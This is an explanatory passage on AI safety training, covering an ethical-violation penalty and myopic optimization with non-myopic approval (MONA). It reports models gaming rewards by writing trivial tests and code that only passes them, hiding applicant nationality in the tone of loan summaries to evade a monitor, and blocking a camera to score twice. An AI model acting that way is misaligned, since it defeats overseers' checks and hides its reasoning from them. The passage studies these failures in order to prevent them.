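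In a text adventure, a language model without the penalty committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. With α at 15%, the rate was 12.7% and the score was 55.5, and with α at 5%, they were 6.2% and 39.5. The fallback was whichever action a violation detector rated best, so the method needed a good detector. Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. The rule becomes stricter only after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is catastrophic.

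### Approving steps instead of results

An agent with an impact penalty can still earn rewards for a plan that nobody else understands. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, developed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) to prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. A MONA agent instead chooses the action a that maximizes

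immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a),

where the approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action led to, so later luck earns it no credit. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer looks ahead.

Training then no longer favours plans whose steps raise the reward only in combination and whose purpose the overseer can't see. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An overseer checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. A model trained with MONA on the same rewards got a lower measured score, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

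In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then accepted or rejected them using only its summaries. The researchers set up the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

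A third experiment used a gridworld in which an agent pushes a box into a hole and a camera ends the game when it sees this. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA led to cheating in none and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%.

Those MONA runs had a perfect overseer. Heath replaced it with overseers that had learned from examples. With the best of these, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original runs, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn to cheat.

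The approval also has to be a real forecast. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on a fixed copy of the model's decisions from each summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the tone influenced the copy's decisions. A prediction market could fail in the same way, since traders who noticed the hidden signal would correctly predict a high score.

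MONA does not prevent harms that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that returned the expected answer for each test. The agent also has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. In a burning building, an overseer would reject blowing up the gas main, but might approve opening a door that lets more air reach the fire.

The drawback is that the agent doesn't learn good plans that the overseer can't foresee. If the overseer accurately forecasts how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent performs at least as well as the expert and can do better. But Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would find anything like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Go has an exact definition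 of winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. With an imperfect score, a strange plan that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit an error. An overseer who can't tell which has to give up the brilliant plans to avoid the ones that exploit errors.
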